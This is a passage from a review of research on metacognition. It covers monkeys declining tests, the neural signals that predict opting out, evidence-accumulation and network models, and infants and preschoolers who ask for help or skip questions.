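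Here a correct answer earned two pellets and declining earned one. As with Foote and Crystal's rats, a guess earned as many pellets on average as declining, so only the time-out after an error, or a dislike of risk, made declining worthwhile. The monkeys still declined selectively, which is to their credit.

The monkeys could see the two test images while they decided, but touching an image did nothing until they had accepted the test. This prevented them from answering before they had chosen whether to take the test. Hiding the images would be a stronger safeguard, since a monkey that spots its answer may hurry to accept. The monkeys took about a fifth of a second longer to decline than to accept. How often they declined depended on how far apart the images had been, but this time difference did not, so Templer and colleagues conclude that the monkeys were not using their own slowness as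 a cue.

These results all come from one species and largely from one laboratory. Hampton (2019), in *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight*, also describes transfer between domains as sometimes weak. A monkey that has learned to decline one kind of test doesn't always apply the skill fully to another kind.

### Declining or looking again

A monkey that has forgotten a picture would often do better to see it again than to settle for a smaller reward. Brown, Basile and colleagues compared these options in *Dissociation of memory signals for metamemory in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)* (2019). In one task, eight monkeys could decline a memory test and get one pellet, or take the test and try for two. In the other, eleven monkeys, including the same eight, could look at the picture again before answering. All eleven liked looking again so much that the experimenters made them touch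 the screen between 6 and 52 times to do it.

In both tasks, the monkeys were more accurate when they chose to take a test straight away than when they had to. This was true even when they decided before the test appeared, so response competition can't be the whole explanation. The advantage was larger when they could see the test images as they decided. Brown and colleagues think that a monkey deciding in advance relies on working memory (the information it is actively holding in mind), and that seeing the images adds a sense of which one is most familiar.

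The monkeys also took longer to decide when the images were visible, as they would if they were weighing this extra information. But Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the monkeys might have been searching the screen for an answer they already had in mind. Either way, a test that hides the images until the monkey has decided gives clearer evidence but probably underestimates what the monkey can do.

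The tubes task, in which an animal can bend down to find hidden food before choosing a tube, needs much less training. Hampton, Zivin and Murray gave it to rhesus monkeys, which looked mainly when they had not seen the food go in. Each tube was equally likely to hold the food whether or not the monkey had watched the hiding, so the monkeys could not tell from the tubes when to look. The experimenters also ran few critical trials to prevent the monkeys from learning a rule.

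Response competition is a problem here too. A monkey that knows which tube holds the food has a strong urge to grab it, which leaves little time for looking into the others. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* raises a similar doubt about apes, which might follow a simple rule of going to food they have seen and searching for food they haven't.

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Do Monkeys Know When They Don’t Know Something?*, Alexandra Rosati and Laurie Santos tested 120 free-ranging rhesus monkeys on an unfamiliar problem. The experimenters put food into one of two tubes that met in a V. Monkeys that saw which tube it went into ran straight there, while those that didn't see ran to the point where the tubes met, from which they could check both. When the experimenters used a single tube with no opening in the middle, the monkeys rarely went to the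 middle, even if they didn't know which end held the food.

The single tube shows that the monkeys went to the centre when it offered a view, and not from ignorance alone. They had no training on the task, so they could not have learned the habit from its rewards. They could still be following the simple rule of going wherever they can see more when they have no known target. *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys* (2025) proposes a stricter standard, under which the animal should look only when it lacks information and should search in a way suited to the particular information it lacks. The results with the V-shaped tubes partly meet this standard.

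Looking is also harder to interpret than declining because an experimenter can set the value of a sure reward, but can only guess how much a macaque minds bending down to look. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in Japanese macaques (Macaca fuscata)*, note that apes and rhesus macaques sometimes look into the tubes even when they have seen where the food went. This need not mean that they have misjudged what they know. If an animal is 95% sure where the food is, and minds the effort of looking as much as it would mind losing 2% of the food, it does better to look.

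### When a clear picture misleads

People often judge their memory of something by how easy it is to see or read, a quality psychologists call fluency. In a 2008 experiment by Rhodes and Castel, people expected to remember words in large print better than words in small print, but they recalled both equally well. *A Similar Basis for Judging Confidence in Monkeys and Humans* (Ferrigno, Bueno and Cantlon, 2019) describes a version of this experiment for monkeys.

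The monkeys had to match line drawings, and they bet on their answers either before or after the test. A large bet won three tokens if the answer was right and lost three if it was wrong, while a small bet always won one. To win the most tokens on average, a monkey should bet large only when it is more than 67% sure of its answer.

Half of the drawings were black and half were light grey, all on white. The monkeys made slightly more large bets on the black drawings, although they matched them no more accurately. This error loses them tokens, because a monkey that is right 60% of the time averages 0.6 of a token by betting large but would get one token for certain by betting small.

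Ferrigno and colleagues take the monkeys' reliance on a cue that lowered their winnings as strong evidence against a purely associative account, because an animal guided by reward should not rely on such a cue. This conclusion is too strong, because a monkey could have learned elsewhere that clear pictures are easier to remember and kept relying on clarity in a task where it didn't help. In the same experiments, monkeys bet more on complex and unusual drawings, which they also matched more accurately, so relying on appearance often worked.

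The result also complicates the case for private monitoring, because anyone watching could have used a drawing's contrast to predict which way the monkey's bets would lean. This doesn't overturn Hampton's result, since his monkeys declined the probe trials when there had been no picture to judge. But it does mean that a monkey's confidence, like a person's, can combine the state of its memory with a guess about what is usually memorable. Beran and Friedlein point out in *Will Monkeys Wager Differently as a Function of Stimulus Fluency* that there has been very little research on fluency in animals, so it is unclear how often such cues mislead them.

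## Monkeys that take a sure reward, and the neurons that predict it

In the experiments described so far, researchers inferred a monkey's confidence from its choices. Kiani and Shadlen also recorded from neurons while their two monkeys judged the moving dots, to see whether the neurons' activity predicts which trials a monkey will decline.

The monkeys were more accurate on trials they chose to answer than on forced ones, even when the dots repeated an identical sequence, as they did on half of the trials in 114 of the 200 sessions. A monkey following a rule based on the display, such as "take the sure drink when few dots move together", could not show this gap, because it would treat all the repeats alike or decline some at random. Something that varied inside the monkey must have affected both its accuracy and its decision to opt out.

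### Intermediate firing before an opt-out

Kiani and Shadlen looked for this variation in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of the parietal cortex where each neuron fires when a monkey plans to look at a particular part of the screen. For each of 70 neurons, they placed one direction target in that part and the other on the opposite side. While the dots moved, the neuron's firing rose before the monkey chose the target in the neuron's part of the screen, and fell before it chose the opposite one. On trials when the monkey later opted out, firing was already between these levels before the sure target appeared.

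An intermediate average firing rate before opt-outs doesn't by itself show that the monkey was undecided. Suppose a neuron fires about 40 times a second before a look at its own target and 10 times before a look at the other, with a standard deviation of 5 in each case. If the monkey had a firm view on every trial it declined, half the time in favour of each target, the average would be 25, but single trials would cluster around 10 and 40, with an overall standard deviation of about 16. If the monkey were undecided, single trials would cluster around 25 with a much smaller spread. Kiani and Shadlen found that firing before opt-outs varied significantly less than a mixture of the two firm states would. This rules out a firm view on every declined trial, though the monkeys may still have had one on some.

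The link also held on single trials. The further a neuron's firing was from its middle level just before the sure target appeared, the less likely the monkey was to opt out. This remained true after Kiani and Shadlen subtracted the neuron's average response to each strength and direction of motion, and on replays of identical dots. So chance fluctuations in firing were correlated with differences in opting out that the stimulus didn't explain. Each neuron's effect was small, as expected if a large population contributes to the decision.

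Kiani and Shadlen also tested whether the early signal could have come from the monkeys preparing to look at the sure target, whose position they could anticipate. They recorded from 19 neurons that responded to that position. Until the target appeared, these neurons fired weakly, and their firing did not predict whether the monkey would opt out. The early signal that predicted opting out was in the neurons involved in choosing between the two directions.

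### Reading confidence from evidence and time

Kiani and Shadlen explain both the choices and the opt-outs with one model, which works as follows:

1. At each moment, the motion supplies a small piece of evidence, positive for rightward and negative for leftward. Its average size is proportional to the share of dots moving together, and noise makes it vary.
2. The brain adds the pieces together. The running total starts at zero and wanders, drifting towards the correct side.
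3. The adding stops when the total reaches a fixed bound on either side, or when the dots vanish.
4. The sign of the total determines the direction the monkey chooses.
5. The size of the total and the time it took to build up determine the odds that this choice is correct. If the odds are below a threshold and the sure target is available, the monkey takes it.

The fifth step uses the formula

log odds of rightward = log [ Σ p(v at time t | right, C) × p(C) / Σ p(v at time t | left, C) × p(C) ]

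where v is the total, t is the time at which the adding stopped and C is the strength of the motion. The sums run over every strength used in the experiment, because the monkey doesn't know which one it is watching.

Time matters because the monkey doesn't know how strong the motion is. Suppose that on half of the trials the motion is strong and adds 1 unit of evidence per step on average, and on the other half it is weak and adds 0.1. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 unit per step. A total of +2 makes rightward 98% likely if the motion is strong but only 60% likely if it is weak. If the total reaches +2 after one step, the motion is probably strong, and the chance that rightward is correct is 86%. If the total is still only +2 after nine steps, the motion is almost certainly weak, since strong motion would have brought it to about 9. The chance that rightward is correct is then only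 61%. With a sure drink worth 0.8, the monkey should choose rightward if the total reaches +2 after one step, but take the sure drink if it is +2 after nine.

The model has three adjustable numbers: how strongly motion drives the evidence, how far the bounds are from zero, and the threshold for opting out. Kiani and Shadlen set them using the monkeys' opt-out rates and their accuracy when there was no sure target. The model then predicted how accurate the monkeys would be when they passed up the sure target, and accounted for 95% of the variation. This supports the model better than a close fit would, because Kiani and Shadlen had not used those results to set the numbers.

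*Choice Certainty Is Informed by Both Evidence and Decision Time* (Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen, 2014) separated the effect of decision time on confidence from that of accuracy. People reported the direction of moving dots and their confidence with a single eye movement. On some trials with weak motion, the experimenters played the most recent 160 milliseconds of the display backwards to cancel the evidence it had supplied. On these trials, the five people in this test took on average about 220 milliseconds longer to decide and were less confident, even though they were about as accurate as without the reversal. Slow decisions usually reflect weak evidence, so it makes sense to trust them less, but in this test the extra time did not mean lower accuracy.

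This model makes the associative account more precise. Kiani and Shadlen suggest that a monkey could learn by association which combinations of total and time lead to a reward, and they think this removes the need for a metacognitive explanation. But the learned cue would be the state of the monkey's own evidence, which an onlooker can't see. The model therefore specifies the signal that a monkey monitors, as Crystal asked defenders of metacognition to do, without requiring the monkey to think about its own mind. Kiani and Shadlen leave open whether an animal that does feel unsure bases that feeling on signals like these.

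### Changing the signals

Recordings show that firing and opting out are correlated, but not that one causes the other. Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues tested for a causal link in *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision* (2014) by changing the neural activity that carries the evidence. In MT and MST, two areas of the visual cortex, neighbouring neurons respond best to motion in the same direction. At 63 sites in these areas in two monkeys, they passed a weak electric current through a cluster of such neurons on half of the trials while the dots moved.

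Overall, the monkeys opted out no more often than usual, although they could have treated this strange input as a reason to do so. But they opted out less when the dots moved in the direction the stimulated neurons preferred, and more when the dots moved the opposite way. The current had about the same effect as making an extra 11% of the dots move in the preferred direction. It also biased the monkeys' choices towards that direction. Across sites, the shifts in opting out and in choices had a correlation of 0.87.

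Fetsch and colleagues then estimated the effect of the current from the opt-outs alone, and the model correctly predicted which directions the monkeys would choose on stimulated trials. They did not have to change the threshold or the way the model converts evidence into confidence. At eight sites, they also tried a current ten times as strong, which spreads to neurons that prefer other directions and so blurs the signal. The monkeys became less accurate, and their opt-out rate rose from 45% to 49%. So the monkeys could opt out more often when stimulation made their evidence worse.

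These results support the idea that the same evidence drives the choice and the confidence in it. They also show that the monkeys' confidence depended on how strong the evidence was, with no effective check on whether it was genuine. When the dots drifted weakly against the preferred direction, the current could make a monkey choose wrongly and be more willing to commit to that choice. The monkeys did not correct for this on stimulated trials, although they would have earned more by doing so. Researchers can run a similar test on a language model by altering its internal activity and seeing whether it declines more often.

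Silencing neurons in MT has a comparable effect. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* reports that using light to quiet a small group of these neurons shifted both the monkeys' choices and their confidence, but only temporarily.

Other interventions change opting out without changing accuracy. Komura, Nikkuni, Hirashima and colleagues (2013), in *Responses of pulvinar neurons reflect a subject's confidence in visual categorization*, recorded from the pulvinar, a visual part of the thalamus deep in the brain. Most of its responses did not depend on which category the monkey saw, but they were weaker when the monkey opted out. When they silenced the pulvinar on one side of the brain, the monkeys opted out more often, but only for targets on the opposite side of the visual field, and they categorised as well as before.

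That last detail allows another explanation, because a monkey that had become reluctant to respond to targets on one side might opt out of those trials even if its confidence hadn't changed. In *Dorsal pulvinar inactivation leads to spatial selection bias without perceptual deficit*, two monkeys had to tell red targets from orange and yellow distractors. Silencing part of the pulvinar on one side biased where they chose to look but didn't affect how well they told the colours apart. As noted earlier, interfering with part of the frontal cortex can impair confidence judgements alone. Together, these findings suggest that the choice and the opt-out use the same evidence but that later stages can affect them separately.

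It is less clear how far either depends on LIP. Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch (2024), in *Neural basis of concurrent deliberation toward a choice and degree of confidence*, count one study in which silencing the area had no effect on behaviour and at least four that support a causal role for it in visual decisions. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* may help explain the disagreement, because it found that monkeys can recover from the loss of LIP activity. If other areas can make up for LIP, the signal Kiani and Shadlen found there may be one of several copies.

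### Confidence during the choice or after it

Researchers disagree about when confidence arises. In a parallel model, the brain works out the choice and the confidence at the same time from the same evidence. In a serial model, it makes a choice and then uses further evidence to judge whether that choice was right. Kiani and Shadlen's monkeys could have made that judgment in the half second or more they had after the dots vanished. But how quickly LIP firing built up while the dots were still moving also predicted whether the monkeys would opt out, which suggests that confidence begins to form early.

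Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch removed the delay. Their two monkeys watched moving dots and could respond at any time by looking at one of four targets, each of which stood for a direction (left or right) and a bet (high or low). A high bet earned more juice if the direction was correct but led to a wait of two to three seconds if it was wrong. A low bet earned less juice and had no penalty. Unlike an opt-out, a low bet still required the monkeys to judge the direction, and they remained fairly accurate when they bet low.

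When the monkeys chose wrongly, they bet high more often if the motion was strong. The parallel model predicted this. The other model, in which the brain keeps gathering evidence after it has chosen, predicted the opposite, because strong motion should quickly reveal the mistake. The parallel model also fitted the monkeys' choices, bets and response times better overall.

Recordings from 407 LIP neurons were consistent with the behaviour. Activity began to predict both the direction and the bet about 200 milliseconds after the dots started moving. It predicted the direction best around the time of the eye movement, and the bet best about 100 milliseconds later. Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch suggest that the monkeys may have kept evaluating the evidence in case they needed to change their minds, though the late signal could also reflect the expected reward.

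The experiment shows that monkeys can form confidence in parallel with a choice when they have to report both at once, but they may keep revising it when they have more time. In *Separable neural signatures of confidence during perceptual decisions*, people sorted sequences of tilted patterns into two categories. They tended to settle on an answer before the sequence ended but kept monitoring the later patterns to assess their confidence. Goueytes, Stockart and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence*, link this assessment, and changes of mind, to areas outside the parietal cortex. A plausible reading of these results is that confidence starts to form with the choice and the brain revises it if there is time. A monkey may therefore judge its chance of being right better when the opt-out appears after a delay than when it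 has to decide immediately whether to take it.

*A population representation of the confidence in a decision* (Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2025) used recordings of 54 to 203 LIP neurons at a time to predict whether a monkey's choice was correct from activity just before the eye movement. Neurons that favored the chosen answer predicted this better than neurons that favored the other answer. This is puzzling because it contradicts many models that treat a decision as a race between two totals, one for each answer, in which the first to reach its bound wins. The winning total is always at the same level when the race ends, so in these models, confidence depends on how far behind the losing total is.

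The average firing on the winning side reached a standard level, but individual neurons differed. Some fired more after strong motion and quick decisions, and others after slow ones. These differences cancel out in the average, but together they carry information about the evidence and the time taken, which determine confidence in Kiani and Shadlen's model. The monkeys in these recordings had no way to bet or opt out, so Zylberberg and Shadlen show that the information was available, but not that the monkeys used it.

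### Artificial networks that opt out

Computer models can test how simple a circuit can be and still produce this behaviour. Wei and Wang (2015), in *Confidence estimation as a stochastic process in a neurodynamical system*, simulated a circuit of 2,048 excitatory and 512 inhibitory neurons. Each excitatory cell responds most strongly to one direction of motion, and cells tuned to similar directions excite one another. Groups tuned to different directions suppress one another through the inhibitory cells. Usually one group wins and keeps firing after the dots have gone, which preserves the decision in memory.

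The sure target adds input to a third group of cells. If the cells for one direction are already clearly more active than those for the other, they suppress the third group and the circuit selects that direction. If the two directions are still about equally active, the third group can become the most active, and the circuit selects the sure target. On identical trials, random noise determines the outcome. The difference in activity between the two directions works as a measure of confidence, even though the circuit doesn't calculate probabilities.

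Kiani and Shadlen took intermediate firing as evidence that the brain does not simply flip into one of two stable states. But Wei and Wang show that a circuit with stable states can also fire at intermediate levels if it has not yet settled into one of them when the sure target appears. From this circuit, they also predict that monkeys will sometimes change their minds during the delay when confidence is low. Wei and Wang took the circuit from earlier work on decisions, added the input for the sure target and adjusted that input to match how often the monkeys took the sure drink, so the circuit did not learn to opt out.

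In *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, Song, Yang and Wang (2017) had recurrent networks learn from reward instead. A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself, so it can add up evidence and remember it. The network tried responses and received the rewards they earned, without being told which response was correct or how confident it should be. As *Neural networks subtract and conquer* explains, a second network, the "value network", learned to predict the reward from the first network's activity, and training compared this prediction with the actual reward.

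This can teach a network to opt out. Suppose the evidence in some state gives a 60% chance of being right, and the value network predicts a reward of 0.7 of a drink. Taking a sure reward worth 0.8 of a drink is 0.1 better than predicted, so training makes that response more likely in similar states. Committing earns 0.6 on average, which is 0.1 worse than predicted, so training makes committing less likely. Over many trials, the network can come close to the threshold in the payoff rule without being given the rule. The value network's prediction resembles an estimate of confidence, but it only guides learning, and the decision network doesn't use it when choosing.

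*A recurrent neural network framework for flexible and adaptive decision making* describes a network trained on Kiani and Shadlen's task by a different method. Like the monkeys, this network also took the sure target more often when the motion was weaker or briefer.

A small network can learn this, so opting out selectively does not require a separate system for monitoring decisions, or awareness of being unsure. The network needs an internal state that differs between strong and weak evidence, and enough experience of what each response earns in each state. A monkey's success on the dots task is therefore poor evidence that it has anything more elaborate. The networks also don't show that monkeys work in the same way, because several different mechanisms produce the same pattern of choices. A harder test would be whether a network that learned to decline hard displays of dots also declined,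 without new training, memory tests it was likely to fail. Such a network would be a much closer match to the monkeys that carried their betting over from perception to memory.

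## Infants who ask a parent for help

Monkeys often get hundreds or thousands of trials with an opt-out, but a human infant will put up with only about ten. *Infants ask for help when they know they don’t know* (Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider, 2016) adapted Hampton's memory task for 80 infants aged about 20 months, half of whom could decline to choose by turning to a parent.

The infant sat across a table from the parent and an experimenter, who hid a toy under one of two opaque boxes. A curtain then covered the boxes for 3, 6, 9 or 12 seconds. When it opened, the experimenter asked where the toy was, the infant pointed, and the experimenter pushed that box forward so that the infant could look inside. On other trials the experimenter hid the toy behind the closed curtain, so the infant could only guess. Goupil and colleagues call these impossible trials and the others possible trials.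 Each infant had up to two trials at each delay and two impossible trials.

Before the test, all the infants had two impossible trials as training, in which the experimenter ignored any pointing. For half of the infants, the experimenter then asked the parent where the toy was. The parent waited until the infant looked them in the eye, then pushed the correct box forward and said "Here it is, look." For the other half, the control group, the experimenter pushed the correct box forward without involving the parent. During the test, parents in the control group did not respond if their infants looked at them.

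Infants who could ask for help pointed to the correct box 66% of the time, against 56% for the control group. As a share of all trials, they made fewer errors than the control group but gave about as many correct answers. They asked for help more often on impossible trials than on possible ones and, on possible trials, more often after longer delays.

Infants who asked for help always got the toy, so the sure reward was about as large as the full reward for pointing correctly. By the payoff rule, an infant who wanted only toys should have asked every time. Two infants did, and Goupil and colleagues left them out of the accuracy figures because they never pointed. The others may have enjoyed finding the toy themselves, or asking may have been a bother. Nobody can say how unsure an infant had to be before asking without knowing how much these motives mattered.

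### What it costs to give up a guess

Goupil and colleagues argue that the infants would have given more correct answers if the chance to ask had just made them more motivated. Since only the errors changed, the researchers conclude that the infants asked selectively, to avoid mistakes. This argument has a difficulty, which we can see with a simple model.

Suppose an infant either remembers where the toy is and points correctly, or has forgotten and guesses. To be right 56% of the time, like the control group, it must remember on 12% of trials and guess on the other 88%. If it asks for help only when it would otherwise guess, asking should remove as many correct answers as errors, because half of those guesses would have been correct.

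The infants who could ask for help did so on roughly 18% of trials, an average of 1.42 times each in about eight usable trials. The table shows how 100 trials would turn out if infants used those requests in different ways.

| When the infant asks | Correct answers | Errors | Accuracy when pointing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 56 | 44 | 56% |
| On 18 trials at random | 46 | 36 | 56% |
| On 18 trials when it would guess | 47 | 35 | 57% |
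| On 18 trials when it would be wrong | 56 | 26 | 68% |

The observed result is close to the bottom row, but an infant can't follow the policy in that row just by noticing that it has forgotten, because an infant that knew it was about to point to the wrong box could point to the other one. To reach 66% by asking for help only when they would otherwise have guessed, the infants would have had to ask on more than 60% of trials.

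The model fits the impossible trials, where every answer is a guess. Infants who could ask for help gave fewer correct and fewer wrong answers on these trials, and Goupil and colleagues found no sign that errors fell more than correct answers. The model does not fit the possible trials, where errors fell but correct answers did not change significantly. Accuracy on these trials was 69% for infants who could ask and 57% for the control group. The results on possible trials are good evidence that the infants had learned more than just to ask whenever the curtain hid the toy.

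Allowing for faint memories makes the fit worse. If a faint memory would lead an infant to the correct box 60% of the time, asking for help on ten such trials would avoid four errors but lose six correct answers, on average. Trials on which the infant neither pointed nor asked don't improve the fit either. If infants had asked for help when they would otherwise have done nothing, the number of correct answers would have stayed the same, but so would the number of errors. Trials without a response were also about equally common in the two groups.

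Chance may explain part of the mismatch. The infants asked for help so rarely that the model predicts each would lose only about 0.7 of a correct answer over the session. The ten-point difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the true difference could plausibly be from 1 to 19 points. The model's prediction is at the bottom of that range.

Another possibility is that the infants asked for help instead of guessing when they were unsure, and also did better on the trials they answered. Getting help meant getting the toy, which may have kept them interested in the game. The extra correct answers would then have made up for the lucky guesses they gave up, so the unchanged rate of correct answers doesn't rule out higher motivation.

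The design can't separate these explanations, because the forced and chosen trials came from different groups of infants. Hampton could compare forced and chosen trials from the same monkey.

Of the 40 infants who could ask, 14 never did. These 14 were right 56% of the time, the same as the control group, while those who asked on some trials were right 72% of the time. Goupil and colleagues take this as confirmation that asking improved accuracy. But the infants chose whether to ask, and those who did may have been more attentive or understood the game better. The infants who never asked tended to have smaller vocabularies, though the difference was not statistically significant. They may also have been overconfident, or less comfortable asking their parent.

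The link between asking and difficulty is better evidence of monitoring than the difference in accuracy, because it compares each infant's behaviour across trials. But an infant could see that the curtain was closed and sense that a wait had been long, and asking in response to those signs would produce the same link without any check on memory.

### Habit, default and the unresponsive parent

An associative explanation is that the infants learned to avoid trials that rarely brought a toy. Goupil and colleagues reply that two trials at each level of difficulty gave the infants little chance to learn this, and that infants asked no more often late in the session than early on. This is good evidence against a habit learned during the test, but it doesn't rule out one learned earlier, since a 20-month-old has often looked at a parent when stuck and received help.

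Pointing and asking were both available to the infants at the same time, so response competition is also a concern. An infant with no memory to guide its pointing might turn to its parent by default. Goupil and colleagues use the control group to answer both this objection and the idea that asking was an earlier habit. Infants in this group looked towards their parents 0.6 times each on average, but they didn't do so more often after longer delays or on impossible trials. Leaving out the trials with such looks did not significantly change the group's accuracy.

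The control group is good evidence against a strong default that infants have before training. It can't rule out a weaker one, because the group made only about 24 of these looks in total, too few to reveal a modest link with difficulty. It is also weaker evidence against a default that infants pick up during training, which could have taught the other infants that looking at a parent brings the toy.

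Goupil and colleagues also suggest that the infants consciously experienced their uncertainty, since people generally have to be conscious of something to communicate it. Their reasoning depends on the look being a message about the infant's own state of mind. But the look could also be a request for the toy, which an infant could make without thinking about what it knows.

### Sticking with a choice or changing it

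A companion study, *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants* (Goupil and Kouider, 2016), measured confidence after the infant had chosen. A toy was hidden in one of two boxes, and twenty-nine 18-month-olds pointed to a box and then searched it. The toy was in a pocket they couldn't reach, so they had to decide how long to keep trying. After a 3-second delay, they searched longer when they had picked the correct box. After longer delays, when their pointing was no better than chance, there was no such difference.

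Overall, infants did not search less after longer delays, as they should have if they simply searched longer when their memory was stronger. Goupil and Kouider conclude that search time reflected a judgement about the choice.

They then tested 22 infants of the same age with some boxes that looked normal but that only an adult could open. An infant that had picked one of these could ask its parent to open it or reach for the other box. After a 3-second delay, infants were more likely to ask for help if their first choice had been correct. Asking was a sign of doubt in the two-box task with the toy, but here it was a sign of confidence, because it meant keeping to the first choice. An infant's look at a parent can therefore mean confidence or doubt, and researchers have to work out which from what the infant stands to gain by it in that task.

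The third experiment tested 55 infants aged 12 months. A face flashed up briefly on one side of a screen, the infants looked to one side, and the face later reappeared with music in the same place. When the flash was long enough to see, infants who had looked to the correct side waited there longer than those who had looked to the wrong side. Electrodes on their scalps also picked up a larger negative voltage after wrong looks. Neither difference appeared when the flash was too brief to see. Adults show a similar signal, called the error-related negativity, about 100 milliseconds after a mistake, while the infants' signal took about 400 milliseconds.

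These results probably don't explain why the correct answers were unchanged. Infants could keep all their correct answers by asking for help only on errors, but they would have to detect those errors. When the 18-month-olds gave up searching soonest, their first choices had been right about half the time, not less. Goupil and Kouider take this as a sign that search time measures confidence rather than error detection. The least confident infants were apparently guessing, as the simple model assumes, and giving up guesses removes as many correct answers as errors.

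In *Metacognition*, a commentary published with the study, Gliga and Southgate (2016) offer another explanation. An infant might point impulsively, begin to search and only then remember where the toy was. It would then stop searching and switch boxes because it remembered the location, without judging its first choice. Researchers could test this by checking whether infants recall the location before or after they point. Gliga and Southgate also note that psychologists still dispute whether the error-related negativity reflects awareness of errors even in adults.

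*12- and 24-Month-Old Infants’ Search Behavior Under Informational Uncertainty* reports that infants took longer to start searching for a hidden toy the less information they had about where it was. The delay could reflect doubt, or simply the time an infant spends trying to remember.

No one seems to have published an attempt to directly replicate either of the 2016 studies. The nearest support from another laboratory is a conference poster by Kuzyk, Delisle and Poulin Dubois (2018), *I Know That I Know*, which reports that 18-month-olds were more willing to learn from a reliable person when they were unsure of their own knowledge. Replication matters because some well-known findings with toddlers have not held up. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021) repeated a famous test of whether two-year-olds can predict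 what a person with a false belief will do. It tested 160 children with the original materials and included two of the original researchers, but did not find the effect.

### Looking to the adult who knows

The control group's behaviour suggests that 20-month-olds don't use a parent's help selectively unless someone shows them that it is available. But much younger infants can look to the more knowledgeable adult without training. Bazhydai, Westermann and Parise (2020), in *I don't know but I know who to ask*, introduced 30 infants aged 12 months to two friendly strangers. One named each toy that the infant's caregiver put on the table, and the other said "I don't know!" The caregiver then put out two unfamiliar objects and asked which one had a certain made-up name. After that, everyone stayed silent for 15 seconds.

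During the silence, the infants looked first at the knowledgeable stranger on 69% of trials on average, and gave her 65% of their looks overall. While the strangers were naming toys or saying they didn't know, the infants had divided their looks almost evenly, so they weren't just drawn to her.

The infants might have been waiting for an answer from the person who usually gave one. Bazhydai and colleagues think this less likely, because the preference for that person did not grow over the trials, as it would if the infants were learning to expect an answer. The preference was also absent on a warm-up trial with a toy duck and a toy fish, which many infants of this age may be able to name. But there was only one such trial, with usable data from 22 infants. Bazhydai and colleagues suggest mixing familiar and unfamiliar objects during the test. Without that comparison, the study is good evidence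 that infants know whom to look at, but much weaker evidence that they look because they have noticed their own ignorance. It also doesn't show opting out, because the infants had no option to decline.

The two studies' results may differ because the infants knew different things about the adults. The 12-month-olds had just watched one stranger answer several questions, whereas the 20-month-olds in the control group had no sign that their parents knew where the toy was or would tell them. Training may therefore teach infants more about whether asking will work than about how to ask. If so, an infant who doesn't ask may have noticed that it was unsure but not expected an adult to help.

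### Preschoolers who skip questions

Older children can take tests much more like the ones given to monkeys. In *Three-year-old children can access their own memory to guide responses*, Balcomb and Gerken (2008) showed children aged three and a half a film about 15 made-up animals and the things they liked, such as a fire engine. The children then saw an animal and could either touch it and try to pick its favourite thing from two objects, or touch an arrow to skip the question. Afterwards, the children answered every question, including those they had skipped.

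That last step shows how well the children would have done on the items they declined, which the two-box study does not. In the first experiment, the 16 children who used both options were right on 80% of the items they accepted and 61% of those they skipped. In the second, children had to decide before seeing the two objects, and another 16 were right on 78% of accepted items and 56% of skipped ones. Rhesus monkeys had failed a similar version in which they had to decide without seeing the objects.

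The children would thus have done a little better than chance on the items they skipped. Skipping them prevented at least as many correct answers as errors, as the simple model predicts. The children still monitored their memories well enough to tell stronger ones from weaker ones.

The children might have forgotten the skipped items in the few minutes before the second test, which would have exaggerated the difference. To check, Balcomb and Gerken tested another 27 children on all the items right after the film. They scored 64% overall, no better than the 70% in the second experiment, so forgetting probably wasn't the cause.

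About a third of the infants (14 of 40) never asked for help. A similar share of children almost two years older never skipped anything (8 of 25 in the first experiment and 11 of 29 in the second). Being unable to notice doubt is therefore probably not the only reason some children never opt out.

Balcomb and Gerken also consider a simpler account, in which a child accepts a question after finding a strong enough memory and skips it otherwise. They suggest that memory monitoring may be this same process. If so, the disagreement is mostly about terminology, as it partly is for monkeys.

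In Beran, Decker and colleagues' *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task* (2012), children judged whether colours were more pink or more blue. Like the monkeys judging boxes of pixels, they asked for help most often near the midpoint, where the judgement was hardest.

The evidence is less consistent for three-year-olds. UC Davis' *'I don't want to pick!' Preschoolers know when they aren't sure* reports research by Kristen Lyons and Simona Ghetti in which children as young as three knew when they were unsure and used this to guide their decisions. But the three-year-olds in *Two-year-olds’ visual exploration of response options during memory decisions predicts metamemory monitoring* showed no significant ability, as a group, to monitor their memories. Perceptual and memory tasks may place different demands on children, as they do on monkeys that fail to transfer a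 skill between them.

### Why children say they know

Young children who opt out sensibly can still overestimate their knowledge when asked what they know. In a common test, an experimenter shows a child several toys, then puts one in a box without letting the child see which. When asked whether they know what is in the box, many children up to about age six say yes and name a toy. Children as young as three correctly say whether they know if they saw the toy go in or have no idea what it might be.

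Kim, Paulus and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others*, found that three- and four-year-olds tended to judge their own ignorance accurately when deciding whether to tell another person what was in a box. When an experimenter asked the same children whether they knew, they tended to claim to know more than they did. The difference therefore can't be due to one group of children having better insight than another.

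Part of the explanation is that declining requires only a signal that falls below a threshold, while a child who says "I don't know" has to understand the question, apply the idea of knowing to themselves and realise that having a likely answer isn't enough. When a child has just seen a lion, a bear and a sheep, "the lion" may come to mind easily and feel like knowledge.

Limited vocabulary may also hold children back. According to *Gestural and Prosodic Development Act as Sister Systems*, one study followed 64 American children from 14 months. By 22 months, a fifth had turned up their palms to show ignorance, while phrases such as "I don't know" appeared between 22 and 26 months. But three-year-olds have these words and still misuse them, so vocabulary can't be the whole problem.

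Incentives also differ, because a child who guesses wrong in a game can lose the toy, while a false "yes, I know" usually brings no penalty. Balcomb and Gerken, reviewing earlier work, note that young children also tend to confuse what they hope will happen with what they expect. A child could have an accurate signal of doubt and still say yes because it wants to be right.

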